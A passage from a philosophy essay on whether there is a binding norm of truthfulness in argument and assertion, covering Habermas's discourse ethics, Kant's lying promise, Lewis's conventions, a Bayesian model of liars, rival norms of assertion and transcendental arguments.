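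Something like this already happens in court. Barristers argue for conclusions they may not believe, and judges do not expect them to reveal their own opinions. Alexy regards legal argument as a special case of discourse about what people should do. He persuaded Habermas, who had thought of trials as contests between opposing interests. If Alexy is right, one of the most important kinds of argument has no general rule that speakers assert only what they believe. Courts do require witnesses to tell the truth, and barristers may not knowingly mislead the judge about the facts, so the rules of court come close to the narrower norm that Kettner's aim supports.

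### The universalization principle

Habermas wanted to derive a test for moral norms from the rules of discourse. Under his universalization principle (U), as he formulated it in 1983, a norm is valid only if everyone affected can accept the likely consequences of its general observance for the satisfaction of each person's interests, and prefers them to those of the known alternatives. Suppose two villages share a river. A rule that lets the upstream village take all the water in a dry summer would fail this test. A rule that divides the water by the number of people each village has to feed might pass. Kant thought each person could test a moral rule alone, but Habermas wanted the villagers to discuss it.

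He also states a discourse principle (D), which holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it as a participant in a practical discourse. In 1983 he planned to derive (U) from the rules of discourse together with an idea of what it means to justify a norm, and then to infer (D) from (U).

Habermas (1998) gives a compact version of the reasoning in *Communicative Ethics*. He says arguers have to presuppose that nobody who could make a relevant contribution may be excluded, that everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute, that participants mean what they say, and that nobody is under coercion. The villagers downstream can therefore take part and explain what a dry summer does to their crops, and nobody can win their agreement by threatening or deceiving them. If an upstream farmer had claimed to need twice as much water as he did, they might have accepted a rule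 that they would otherwise have rejected. Once exclusion, threats and lies are ruled out, only reasons can decide the matter. Habermas thinks that only reasons that give equal weight to everybody's interests can then succeed, and (U) is supposed to follow.

The last step is the weak point, because the rules give everybody a say but do not determine which reasons are good. Arguments from scripture might convince all the villagers that nobody may draw water on the Sabbath, whatever harm this does them. They could follow every rule of discourse and reach this conclusion without considering how it affects anyone's interests. To exclude such cases, Habermas has to rely on what it means to justify a norm. If it just means giving reasons that convince the participants, (U) doesn't follow. (U) does follow if justifying a norm means showing that its consequences are acceptable to everyone, but only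 because that premise already contains it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that none of Habermas's critics think the derivation works, and neither do his followers, except possibly William Rehg. Steinhoff also rejects it. Seyla Benhabib, who was otherwise sympathetic, proposed dropping (U) and supporting (D) with openly moral premises about universal respect and reciprocity.

Kesselring raises the more practical objection that discourse cannot settle some conflicts. If a taxi has too few seats, someone has to stay behind, however well the passengers argue. It is also hard to imagine slaves and their master reaching abolition through discussion. But the passengers could agree to draw lots, and slavery violates (U) even if no discussion would end it, because the slaves could not freely accept what it does to them. These cases show that discourse is often a poor way to end conflicts,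 but not that (U) is a bad test of which solutions would be fair.

### Tugendhat's charge

The German philosopher Ernst Tugendhat thought that Habermas's procedure was circular, arguing that Habermas had put the moral norms into his definition of discourse and then found them there. Kesselring, who considers this the most serious objection to the theory, includes among Habermas's conditions for discourse that the participants respect one another, have equal rights, and do not lie, cheat or threaten. People who meet all these conditions have already accepted some morality. One could as easily prove that business requires honesty by refusing to call anything dishonest a business. A swindler could accept that definition and continue to swindle, saying only that he is not engaged in business.

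Tugendhat's charge creates a dilemma for the rule of truthfulness. If discourse is truthful by definition, the rule holds in discourse, but the poker woman can say that she is arguing in some other way. If any exchange of reasons counts as discourse, she is taking part in it, but Habermas can no longer rely on the definition to show that she has accepted the rule. The claim that people have no substitute for discourse doesn't resolve this. They have no substitute for exchanging reasons, but they often do that in discussions that fall well short of Habermas's conditions.

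Habermas answers the charge of circularity by denying that the presuppositions of argument are moral norms. Open access to a discussion, he says, concerns who may speak in it and does not imply that any norm of action binds everyone. Likewise, the requirement of truthfulness in discourse is an argumentative duty and not a moral one. In 1983 he had said that some of the second-level rules obviously had ethical content, so this seems to be a change of emphasis, if not of view.

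The reply weakens the charge, because deriving a moral conclusion from non-moral premises would not be circular. But it is also a large concession to the poker woman, who can agree that liars break a rule of argument and still deny that they wrong anybody. Apel would not have made this concession. Steinhoff explains that Apel and his students treat the norms of discourse as moral from the start, and count the principles (U) and (D) among them. They therefore do not need Habermas's derivation, but their position depends entirely on their claim that nobody can dispute the norms without contradiction.

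Kesselring accepts Tugendhat's objection and looks for the foundation of ethics in a certain kind of cooperation, of which discourse is only one example. Discourse would then have moral rules because its participants are cooperating. On this view, a liar might wrong the other participants in the same way that a climber who secretly stops holding the rope wrongs a climbing partner.

### Truthfulness without (U)

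Habermas tries to derive (U) from premises that include the rule of truthfulness, so the failure of the derivation does not count against the rule, just as a mistake in a geometry proof does not cast doubt on the axioms. People who reject (U) can still accept a rule of truthfulness in discourse, for instance because of Kettner's point about shared convictions.

Losing (U), however, would also remove a different way to reach a norm against lying. With (U), people could test lying in general. They might well agree that one should not lie to customers but may lie to a friend about a surprise party. During that discussion they would have to say truthfully which lies they were prepared to accept. So Habermas's theory has room for both a strict rule for discourse and a moral norm, possibly full of exceptions, that people might adopt through discourse. Habermas says that moral obligation attaches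 to the norms people bring into discourse for testing, and that the unavoidable presuppositions of argument cannot create that obligation alone. Without (U), or some other test to replace it, he has the rule for discourse but no argument that lying is morally wrong.

### The retreat of the 1990s

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas reversed the order of the argument. He weakened (D) so that it covered legal as well as moral norms, and inferred (U) from it. In a 1996 essay, published in English in 1998, he called (U) a proposal "arrived at abductively", meaning that he inferred it as the best explanation of how people can argue about moral norms at all.

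In the essay's account, the need for such a principle arises because the members of a modern society no longer share a religion or an idea of the good life, but still want to settle their moral conflicts by giving reasons rather than by force or compromise. All they can be sure of sharing is the practice of deliberating together, so they look for a principle in the features of that practice. Habermas admits that this is "a rather meager basis for justification" and says he has to supplement it with a theory of how modern societies developed.

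According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kettner thinks that with these changes the original project of deriving the moral point of view from the conditions of successful communication disappeared. Amy Allen objects that the theory of modernization makes Habermas's morality Eurocentric, because it treats European modernity as a more advanced stage that other societies have yet to reach. Habermas had anticipated this suspicion and answered that people argue in every culture, and that one could defend (U) by deriving it from what they all presuppose when they argue. He therefore never fully gave up the 1983 derivation, though he added (D) to its premises and only sketched the new version.

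In 1983 Habermas wanted to refute moral sceptics on grounds they had to accept themselves. His later account starts with people who have already decided to convince one another if they can. They have good reason to want truthful partners, but someone who would rather deceive them has simply made a different decision. Habermas still kept the validity claims and the requirement that participants mean what they say. In the interview *Kommunikative Vernunft*, Habermas, Demmerling and Krüger (2016) discuss how speakers can make good on these claims.

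## Whether lying depends on a norm of truthfulness

A liar needs others to believe him, and they usually do because most of what people tell them is honest. Philosophers therefore describe lying as parasitic on truthful speech, and some conclude that a liar relies on the norm he breaks. Others argue that truthfulness is one of the rules that make an utterance an assertion, so that every liar breaks a rule of assertion, however little his lie affects trust.

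### Kant's lying promise

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant imagines a man who needs money. He knows he can never pay it back, but also that nobody will lend him any unless he promises to. Kant argues that if everyone in need made false promises, lenders would laugh at them, and the man could not borrow this way. So he cannot consistently act on his principle and also want everybody else to act on it.

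In "Kant's Formula of Universal Law" (1985), Korsgaard distinguishes three ways of understanding the inconsistency. On the logical reading, promising would no longer exist, so nobody could make a false promise. On the teleological reading, a law of making false promises would conflict with the purpose that promising naturally serves. On the practical reading, which she prefers, the man would defeat his own purpose, because a false promise would no longer get him the money. None of these readings depends on predicting that his own lie will damage people's trust, and it may well not.

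Relying on others to behave differently from oneself is often harmless, though. In an example from the philosopher Barbara Herman, someone plays tennis at ten on Sunday mornings because the neighbours are in church and the courts are empty. If everyone with the same aim did this, the courts would be full. A Kantian can reply that the player's real principle is to play whenever the courts are empty, which everyone could adopt. But the borrower could likewise resolve to make false promises only while most people keep theirs. The obvious difference is that only the borrower deceives someone, a lender who then loses money.

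### Whether strategic speech is parasitic

Habermas makes a similar claim about speech in general, using two terms from the British philosopher J. L. Austin. An illocutionary act is something a speaker does in saying something, such as warning a skater that the ice is thin. A perlocutionary act is something she brings about by saying it, such as frightening him. Habermas holds that speakers can use language to bring about perlocutionary effects only because its original use is to reach agreement through validity claims. When the used-car dealer lies, he talks as an honest dealer would, and his customer wrongly believes that he is trying to reach an understanding with her.

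The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Habermas has changed the meaning of Austin's terms. From the start, he connects illocutionary acts with seeking agreement, and so comes close to assuming what he wants to prove. Austin counted threats as illocutionary acts. A bank robber who says "Hand over the money or I'll shoot" needs the cashier to understand and believe him, but not to agree that he has any right to the money.

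Most commentators think Habermas's argument fails, but they disagree about whether the thesis is true. Steinhoff thinks the dependence runs the other way, so that speech aimed at understanding is one more way people pursue their ends, as when a traveller asks the way to the station because he wants to catch a train. Heath defends the thesis with his own argument, that instrumental and strategic action cannot account for the use of language.

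Game theory gives Heath some support. Game theorists call messages "cheap talk" when they are free to send and commit nobody to anything. Their models always have a possible outcome in which hearers ignore every message, speakers have no reason to choose one message over another, and nobody can do better by changing alone. Self-interest therefore does not guarantee that words carry any information. However, when speakers and hearers want similar enough things, there is usually also an outcome in which words do carry information, even if the speakers care only about their own ends. *Game Theory, Cheap Talk and Post-Truth Politics* says the main difference between two traditions is that the American philosopher David Lewis and game theorists derive truthful signalling from an alignment of interests, whereas Searle, Grice and Habermas explain the norm of truthfulness in other ways.

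Even if Heath is right, dependence alone does not create a norm. The harmless scarlet kingsnake has coloured rings like those of the venomous coral snake. In 2001 the biologist David Pfennig and colleagues reported that predators avoided model snakes with these rings where coral snakes live, but not elsewhere. The kingsnake's disguise depends on a reliable signal in almost exactly the way a lie does, but kingsnakes have not accepted a norm against false signals.

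### A convention of truthfulness and trust

Lewis developed the most precise account of how speakers depend on one another's truthfulness, notably in "Languages and Language" (in Gunderson 1975, *Language, Mind, and Knowledge*). He begins with conventions in general. People in France drive on the right because they expect other drivers to, and each of them wants the others to keep doing so. They could have driven on the left instead, and everybody knows all this. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that sustains itself in this way, though he allows some exceptions.

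Lewis then applies this to language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats a language as a function that pairs sentences with meanings. People are truthful in a language if they utter a sentence only when they believe it is true in that language, and trusting if they believe what is meant by the sentences they hear. A community uses English if its members have a convention of being truthful and trusting in English. Each member expects the others to be truthful and trusting, which gives each a reason to do the same.

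Just as the alternative to driving on the right is driving on the left, the alternative to this convention is being truthful and trusting in some other language, such as Welsh, rather than lying. The convention therefore explains why people who want to be understood in Cardiff or Paris choose the words they do. It gives them a reason to be truthful as long as they also want their listeners to have true beliefs. Pujol wanted the Germans to understand his reports and to be wrong about the invasion, so he had reason to follow the convention about what words mean but not to say what he believed.

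Lewis's condition of trust also needs qualifying. Schwarz, in *Trust and Dyadic Conventions*, objects that if someone told him that elephants are remote-controlled robots, he would not take this as evidence that they are, but at most as evidence that the speaker believes it. He adds that people can be confident that a sentence will be true if anyone utters it, without treating the utterance as evidence, because they may be sure that nobody will ever utter it. An utterance is evidence of rain only if speakers are more likely to make it when it is raining than when it isn't.

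### Davidson's principle of charity

Davidson denied that communication depends on shared conventions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Lewis's view as one of his targets. One of his examples is Mrs Malaprop, who in Sheridan's play *The Rivals* says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. The audience understands her even though no convention gives her words that meaning.

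Davidson's own account starts with an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language. She needs to know what the speaker believes to work out what his words mean, and what his words mean to find out what he believes. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, by which she assumes that he is mostly right about the things they can both see. If he regularly says the same thing when it rains, she can guess that it means "It's raining". People also apply the principle within one language. Davidson imagines that a ketch sails past and a companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls are both two-masted boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. If the companion has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently rather than being mistaken about where the mast is.

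Because the principle concerns what speakers believe, it is compatible with a good deal of lying. Davidson thought interpreters could also learn which sentences a speaker holds true from his lies, if they recognise them as lies. When a child with icing on her chin says "I didn't eat the cake", her parents can learn quite a lot about what she believes and what her words mean. If everyone had always lied, interpretation would be much harder, perhaps impossible, because the interpreter would have no pattern to work with. But the principle is advice to the interpreter and does not govern what speakers ought to say.

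### How much truth communication needs

Suppose a hearer thinks rain as likely as not. There are 1,000 people she might ask, of whom 900 report the weather truly and 100 report the opposite. She picks one at random, who says that it is raining. The chance of her hearing this was 0.9 if it is raining and 0.1 if it isn't. By Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, her credence in rain should now be

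(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.900.

If one of the 900 becomes a liar, the same calculation gives 0.899. Each further liar lowers the result by another 0.001, so no single additional liar suddenly ruins communication. With 500 truthful speakers, a report of rain leaves her credence at 0.5 and so carries no information. With fewer than 500, she does better to believe the opposite of what she hears. With 100, a report of rain should make her 90 per cent confident that it is dry.

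Her credence before she hears the report matters too. If she is in a desert and gives rain a chance of 0.1, a report of rain from the original population raises her credence to 0.5. A report of something as unlikely as robot elephants would hardly raise her credence, even with the same 900 truthful speakers in the population.

A population in which most people lie is unstable, though. Once hearers believe the opposite of what they hear, a liar has to tell the truth to mislead them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls double bluffing. If everyone went on saying "It's raining" only when they thought it was dry, and hearers took it that way, on Lewis's account they would all be speaking truthfully in a language in which those words mean it is dry. So the parasitism thesis is right that nobody could lie successfully in a community where everyone always lied and everyone knew it.

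The calculation doesn't depend on whether speakers are sincere, so the result would be the same if the 100 unreliable speakers were honest people who had misread their barometers. Badly misinformed liars could even be reliable about the weather. Hearers need reports that tend to be true, and speakers' truthfulness helps only when their beliefs also tend to be accurate.

Communication therefore needs a reliable pattern, but that need does not by itself forbid any single lie. The 101st liar can agree that he depends on the 899 people who are still truthful, and that things would go badly if they all lied too, while correctly pointing out that they won't.

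In *What's the Good of Language?*, Berstler offers him an answer. She accepts Lewis's conventions of truthfulness and trust and argues that they create obligations of fair play. The 101st liar benefits from other people's restraint without showing any himself, which is unfair even if his lie makes almost no difference. On her account, only the liar breaks the convention, not the misleader, so Mary's true remark about Valentino's mononucleosis would not be unfair in this way. A bald-faced lie would be, even though it deceives nobody because everyone knows it is false.

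This explains why a single lie might be wrong much better than the statistics do. But it relies on the moral principle that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme should do their share, which philosophers dispute. Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who take turns entertaining the whole street over a public-address system. Someone who has enjoyed listening from his window doesn't obviously owe them a day of his own. Nobody can decline the benefits of a shared language either. The poker woman could accept everything Lewis says about conventions and still agree with Nozick about fairness.

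Simpson (1992), in *Lying, Liars and Language*, looks instead at the relation between a liar and the person he lies to. He defines lying as intentional untruthfulness plus an insincere invocation of trust. On this view, the dealer takes advantage of people's general honesty and also asks this particular customer to trust him. That seems closer to what customers resent. The conclusion that he wrongs her still requires the moral premise that people should not invite trust in order to abuse it, but few people reject that premise.

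### Truth, belief and knowledge norms

A rule that applied to every assertion would apply to the 101st liar as much as to the first. Williamson's proposal has this form: one must assert something only if it has a certain property. Philosophers have spent some thirty years arguing about which property that is. The main candidates are that the statement is true, that the speaker believes it, that she knows it, and that she has adequate justification for believing it. These norms give different verdicts on the following assertions:

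| Assertion | Truth norm | Belief norm | Knowledge norm | Justification norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dealer's lie about the car | breaks it | breaks it | breaks it | breaks it |
| Ibbieta's lie, which happens to be true | follows it | breaks it | breaks it | breaks it |
| "I have a cat at home", when burglars have just stolen the cat | breaks it | follows it | breaks it | follows it |
| "It's 4:35", read from a stopped clock that happens to be right | follows it | follows it | breaks it | follows it |
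| Lackey's creationist teacher, who tells pupils that humans evolved | follows it | breaks it | breaks it | follows it |

Only the belief and knowledge norms prohibit every insincere assertion in the table. The belief norm is the norm of truthfulness, and the knowledge norm includes it because knowing something requires believing it. The truth norm permits Ibbieta's assertion, and the justification norm permits the teacher's, unless one adds a requirement that speakers believe what they say.

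Much of the support for the knowledge norm comes from the way people talk. "It is raining but I don't know that it is raining" sounds almost as odd as Moore's sentence about belief. Williamson's explanation is that the norm requires the speaker to know both halves of the sentence. If she knows the second half, it is true, so she doesn't know the first. She therefore cannot assert the sentence without breaking the norm. It also seems wrong to tell the holder of a lottery ticket "Your ticket did not win" merely because the odds were a million to one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* adds that a speaker who answers a challenge with "Well, I think so" seems to be retreating from her original claim.

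People also challenge assertions by asking "How do you know?", which seems to assume that speakers should know what they assert. But they ask "Are you sure?" just as readily, and by the same reasoning speakers should be certain. The cases of the cat and the clock are evidence against the knowledge norm, since most people would say both speakers answered properly. Williamson replies that the cat owner broke the norm but acted reasonably, and so deserves no blame.

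John Turri (2013) tested such cases on ordinary people. In one story, Maria believes she owns a 1990 Rolex because her inventory lists one, but the inventory is wrong. Most participants said she should not tell a guest that she has the watch. This seemed to support a norm that requires truth. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel (2019) noticed that Maria knows her inventory is occasionally mistaken, and that Turri had asked what she *should* say, not what she was permitted to say. When they changed these details, a majority found her assertion acceptable. Markus Kneer (2017) got similar results, and later found them in several cultures. Marsili and Alex Wiegmann (2021) showed that Turri's participants had taken "should" to mean what would serve Maria's aims. When the question was clearly about permission, participants also accepted justified statements that turned out to be false.

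So the experiments now support the justification norm, which doesn't require speakers to believe what they say. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to find truthfulness among the rules of assertion, but less so than it first appears, because most of these studies concern honest speakers who are wrong, or right only by luck. Kneer also found that people do not think a hunch is enough for an assertion, which shows that belief alone is not sufficient. But studies of sincere speakers provide little evidence about whether belief is necessary.

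A belief norm also requires nothing of speakers after they have spoken. In an example from *Honest but Wrong* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues 2026), a legal assistant relies on an outdated rule and tells a client that she has 30 days to appeal, but soon learns that the deadline is 15 days. *Honest but Wrong* proves that, in its formal model, a duty to say only what one believes never requires the assistant to correct the honest mistake. Requiring the correction takes a second duty, which forbids leaving the client with a belief that the assistant has given up.

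### Cheating at chess

A norm of truthfulness has to be one that liars can break while still making assertions. Chess has similar rules, which players can break while still playing chess. In a 1994 game against Judit Polgár at Linares, Garry Kasparov put a knight down, let go of it for a fraction of a second, and then moved it to a different square. The rules required him to leave it where it was. Kasparov said afterwards that he had not noticed letting go. Polgár did not complain, the game continued, and Kasparov won.

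A chess player who makes an illegal move, such as moving a bishop straight up the board, can still be playing chess. Under tournament rules, the arbiter takes the move back and gives the opponent two extra minutes, and a second illegal move normally loses the game. But a player who ignored the rules altogether would no longer be playing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* gives the example of someone who moves pawns as if they were bishops while the opponent raises no objection. Similarly, if a speaker's statements never had any connection to what he believed, his hearers might doubt that he was asserting anything. An ordinary liar is more like a cheat, who follows most of the rules and needs his opponent to think he is following the rest.

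The comparison therefore shows how truthfulness can be a constitutive norm even though liars break it, but it does not explain why lying is wrong. A cheat who slips a pawn off the board while his opponent looks away wrongs her because he deceives someone who had agreed to play by the rules. Two friends who let each other take moves back also break the rules of chess, but they do no wrong. Similarly, most people would permit a lie that saves a life, although it breaks the norm of assertion. Whether a constitutive norm gives anyone a reason to comply is the problem of step 4.

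Marsili argues that calling a rule "constitutive" adds little. Williamson counts a rule as constitutive if changing it would, strictly speaking, produce a different practice. By this standard every rule of football is constitutive, even the rule that a player who takes a free kick may not touch the ball again until another player has. "Constitutive" then means only that a rule applies to an activity directly. The rule against speaking with one's mouth full, by contrast, applies to assertions only because it applies to everything people say at the table. If Marsili is right, calling truthfulness constitutive of assertion gives it no more authority than the free-kick rule has.

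Peter Pagin doubts that assertion resembles a game. Chess players rarely disagree about the rules, and can look them up when they do. Philosophers have argued for decades about the norm of assertion by appealing to their intuitions about odd sentences, yet they make and understand assertions without difficulty. This would be surprising if people recognised assertions by knowing which norm governs them. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp reply that speakers agree about particular cases and only philosophers disagree about the general rule, but philosophers also disagree about what the cases show. Herman Cappelen goes further and holds that the standards people apply to speech vary so much with the situation that there is no such type of act as assertion.

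### Assertion without a norm of truthfulness

Several accounts describe assertion without mentioning norms. One, based on Paul Grice's work on meaning, uses only the speaker's intentions. To assert that it is raining is to intend the hearer to believe it, to intend her to recognise that intention, and to intend this recognition to be part of her reason for believing it. Liars have these intentions too. The account has trouble with a defendant who repeats a denial he knows nobody believes, because he doesn't intend to convince anyone. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish avoid part of this difficulty by saying that the speaker intends only to give the hearer a reason to think he believes what he says.

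According to Robert Stalnaker, an assertion that the other speakers accept adds its content to the common ground, which is what they all take for granted together. Supposing something for the sake of argument does this too, so the effect doesn't distinguish assertion from supposition. On Pagin's own account, an assertion is an utterance that is informative on the face of it. Speakers typically produce such an utterance partly because they believe it is true, and hearers typically become more confident of its content. Lying then departs from what typically happens rather than breaking a rule, which fits the example of the weather reports well.

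Accounts like these can also explain the odd sentences. Perhaps someone who asserts something represents herself as knowing it, though no norm requires her to know it. If so, a liar misrepresents himself, and any wrong in this comes from a general moral norm against misleading people, which applies equally to forged signatures and disguises.

Other philosophers think that assertion does involve norms, but that these concern what follows from making an assertion. Peirce held that a speaker accepts liability to penalties if her assertion is untrue. Robert Brandom holds that she commits herself to defending her claim against appropriate challenges, and entitles her hearers to repeat it and draw conclusions from it. Michael Rescorla argues that no norm governs when it is proper to assert something, and that speakers need only defend or withdraw an assertion when somebody challenges it. He has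 also argued that a norm of truthfulness cannot be essential to assertion. By Rescorla's rule, a dealer who can defend a lie with a convincing forged logbook has met his obligations as an asserter, though not his obligations to the customer.

Katherine Hawley connects assertion to Kant's example by treating every assertion as a promise to speak truthfully. Every lie would then be a broken promise, as step 3 requires. But "Maybe I'll do it" is an assertion, even though "I promise that maybe I'll do it" isn't a promise. And showing that all lies are lying promises wouldn't persuade someone who sees nothing wrong with a lying promise.

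### Cuneo's moral facts

The American philosopher Terence Cuneo makes the boldest claim about what speaking presupposes. Cuneo (2014), in *Speech and Morality*, argues from the fact that people speak to the conclusion that there are moral facts. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. People assert, promise, command and perform other speech acts.
2. They do so by altering their rights, responsibilities and obligations towards their audience.
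3. Some of these rights, responsibilities and obligations are moral.
4. So there are moral facts.

Step 2 is easiest to see with promises. Someone who says "I promise to drive you to the airport" gives her friend a right to complain if she stays in bed. Cuneo thinks assertion works similarly, making a speaker responsible to her hearers for what she says. If so, speech requires that there be moral facts, not merely that speakers believe in them. James Edwin Mahon's review of *Speech and Morality* points out that, on this view, morality could not come from God's commands or from a social contract, because commanding and agreeing are speech acts, which would already require moral facts.

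In the same review, Mahon argues that Cuneo does not establish that moral facts are necessary for speech acts. Mahon compares three kinds of theory. Grice's involves only speakers' intentions to affect their hearers, Searle's and Alston's involve norms, and Cuneo's and Nicholas Wolterstorff's involve moral norms. Cuneo has to rule out the first two kinds to reach his conclusion. *Moral Realism, Speech Act Diversity, and Expressivism* adds that Cuneo considers too few types of speech act. It also argues that expressivists, who think that moral statements express attitudes rather than describe facts, have good replies to each of his objections.

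Chess illustrates the gap between the second kind of theory and the third. A player who deliberately touches her knight must move it if she legally can, and her opponent gains a right to insist that she does. Hardly anyone would infer from this that there are moral facts. Cuneo would have to show that a hearer's right to complain of a lie is different in kind from the chess opponent's right.

An opponent can also doubt that the rights have to be real for the practice to work. For centuries gentlemen fought duels because they believed that an insult gave the injured man a right to satisfaction. Dueling had elaborate rules and worked as its participants expected, whether or not anyone had that right. People might likewise hold one another responsible for their assertions because they believe in the rights involved, even if those rights aren't real.

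## From a norm one must accept to a norm that binds

The gentlemen who fought duels may have sincerely accepted a right to satisfaction that nobody had, and arguers could likewise accept a norm of truthfulness that doesn't bind them. Suppose steps 1 to 3 succeed, so that the poker woman has to accept such a norm whenever she argues. Step 4 is the claim that she is therefore bound by it. She could reply, as the Canadian philosopher Barry Stroud (1935–2019) did to arguments of this type, that people may have to believe something that isn't true. Or she could borrow an objection from the Israeli philosopher David Enoch and say that truthfulness is only a rule for arguers and nothing obliges her to be one.

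### Having to believe something

In *Individuals* (1959), the British philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that objects go on existing when nobody perceives them. A woman who returns to her office in the morning takes the desk in front of her to be the one she left the night before. Strawson held that people could not recognise things in this way unless objects lasted unperceived. Stroud replied in 1968 that people only have to believe that objects last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a sceptic could say of any statement S that is supposed to be necessary for language that it is enough "if we believe that S is true".

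Philosophers now call a transcendental argument ambitious if it concludes that something is so, and modest if it concludes only that we must believe it or that it must appear so to us. Stroud accepted that one way of thinking can require another. But an ambitious argument goes from how people think to how things are, so it has to cross what he called a "bridge of necessity". He saw two ways to cross it, verificationism and idealism. Verificationism holds that a sentence has meaning only if we can find out whether it is true, and idealism denies that there is a gap between the world and how it appears to us. Either view would refute the sceptic by itself, which would make the transcendental argument unnecessary.

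Stern (2017), in *Silencing the Sceptic?*, points out that Stroud's objection fails against "I think, therefore I am". Nobody could reply that a thinker only needs to believe that she exists, because believing is a kind of thinking and she has to exist to do it. Stern also asks why we should know more about what one thought requires of another than about what thought requires of the world. But he reaches a conclusion similar to Stroud's for a different reason. A sceptic who distrusts her own eyes will hardly trust a philosopher's claims about what is necessary for what, so arguments that rest on such claims are unlikely to persuade her.

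For truthfulness, the ambitious conclusion is that arguers ought to be truthful, and the modest one is that they have to accept that they ought to be. Steps 1 to 3 establish at most the modest conclusion, that the poker woman cannot deny the norm while she is arguing. Rähme observes that such a conclusion isn't a moral statement. It describes what a person is free to believe. A historian might similarly report that no medieval monk could seriously doubt his duty to obey the abbot, and the report could be true whether or not the monks had that duty.

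Peirce, whom Apel admired, came to distrust arguments that an assumption is true because people cannot do without it. In a passage that Stern quotes, Peirce says he may need to have $500 in the bank because he has written cheques for that amount, but he has never found that needing the money affected his balance.

### Whether the gap matters in ethics

Many philosophers think moral values depend in some way on the people who hold them, unlike money in a bank, which exists or doesn't exist whatever the customer needs to believe. Stern thinks this dependence is a good reason to expect more from transcendental arguments in ethics than elsewhere, and he illustrates it with an argument that Korsgaard found in Kant. To choose a piece of chocolate cake rationally, you must regard eating it as good. It isn't good in itself, so you must think it is good because it satisfies some need or desire of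 yours. But you can't think that satisfying you makes something good unless you regard yourself as valuable.

The conclusion is only about how you must regard yourself. That would disappoint someone who thinks value is independent of us, but not someone who thinks things have value because people value them. Similarly, if norms exist only because people accept them, a norm that every arguer must accept is about as secure as a norm can be.

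The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that Satan could also use the argument from the cake. He makes choices too, so he would have to regard his own devilish nature as valuable. Truthfulness faces a related problem, because people accept many norms and some of them conflict. Pujol accepted, for good reasons, a duty to deceive the Germans. Even if he also had to accept truthfulness in order to reason, it doesn't follow that truthfulness mattered more. If norms get their authority from being accepted, one that people cannot help accepting need not outrank one they have chosen after careful thought.

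### Silencing the sceptic

Apel draws a stronger conclusion. He thinks the sceptic's position contradicts itself and is therefore false. Philosophers call such arguments retorsive, from the Latin for "to bend back", because they turn the sceptic's own act against her. Stern tests the method on someone who doubts that she has free will. To doubt something, she must take herself to be weighing reasons, and she can't do that without taking herself to be free. So in doubting her freedom she contradicts herself.

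But she might still be unfree, and then she could not even think the truth about herself without contradiction, which is more disturbing than the doubt she began with. The poker woman can similarly say that perhaps there is nothing wrong with lying in argument, and the rules of argument prevent anyone from saying so.

Stern considers the reply that doubting requires people to be free, not just to think they are. That would show that the doubter is free, but the argument would no longer need to show that she contradicts herself. One could simply say that she doubts, that only free beings can doubt, and that she is therefore free. Likewise, if people could not argue unless the norm of truthfulness really held, the fact that they argue would establish the norm, whether or not anyone had contradicted herself.

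Some Kantians answer that agents need nothing beyond what they must assume in order to act. Stern is not reassured by this answer about free will and calls it "the worst kind of sceptical nightmare", because it would have us rely on something that may be an illusion. The answer is more persuasive about norms. Whether we are free is a question of fact, but norms concern what to do, and people deciding what to do may reasonably start from the norms they can't avoid. The poker woman, however, is asking whether she may lie in her next debate. Everyone agrees that she can accept the norm and still lie, so she still has to decide whether to do so.

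### If every moral truth can be asserted

Rähme proposes to get from the modest conclusion to the ambitious one by adding the premise that a moral statement can be true only if somebody could assert it. He presents the argument as a scheme that applies to any moral statement p. Here p is the statement that lying in argument is wrong.

| Line | Scheme | Applied to lying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
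| 1 | It is performatively inconsistent to try to assert that not-p. | Anyone who tries to assert that lying in argument is not wrong falls into performative inconsistency. | Premise |
| 2 | If so, it is not assertable that not-p. | If so, nobody can assert that lying in argument is not wrong. | Premise |
| 3 | If not-p, then it is assertable that not-p. | If lying in argument is not wrong, somebody can assert that it isn't. | The assertability premise |
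| 4 | It is not assertable that not-p. | Nobody can assert that lying in argument is not wrong. | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 5 | Not-not-p. | It is not the case that lying in argument is not wrong. | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | p. | Lying in argument is wrong. | Line 5 |

The argument is valid, so an opponent has to reject one of the three premises. The assertability premise would be false of truths in general. Before there were any speakers, it was true that nobody asserted anything, and nobody could have asserted that truth. Rähme restricts the premise to morality, where he finds it at least not wildly implausible. Moral statements are supposed to guide people's behaviour and help them judge what others do, and a statement that nobody could assert seems badly suited to that. He requires only that somebody could assert the statement, even if nobody could justify it.

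But a moral truth may be able to guide people without being announced. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it could be right to do some things in secret that it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly quiet. Sidgwick asserted the opinion in a book, so it isn't a counterexample, but it suggests that a moral truth doesn't have to be fit for public assertion to guide people.

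The premise is also less convincing in line 3, where the argument needs it to cover the claim that lying in argument is *not* wrong. A duty nobody could state would be strange, because people could hardly hold one another to it. But if there is no duty, nobody has to be guided by anything, and it is hard to see why the absence of a duty should depend on whether anyone can assert it. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing is right or wrong, could add that her denial isn't a moral statement. Rähme sets nihilists aside by assuming from the start that some moral statements are true, and he says that his account is useless against a moral sceptic.

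He also recasts the argument in a form that does without the assertability premise:

1. Someone asserts something.
2. It is performatively inconsistent to assert that lying in argument is not wrong.
3. If so, then necessarily, if someone asserts something, lying in argument is wrong.
4. So necessarily, if someone asserts something, lying in argument is wrong.
5. So if someone asserts something, lying in argument is wrong.
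6. So lying in argument is wrong.

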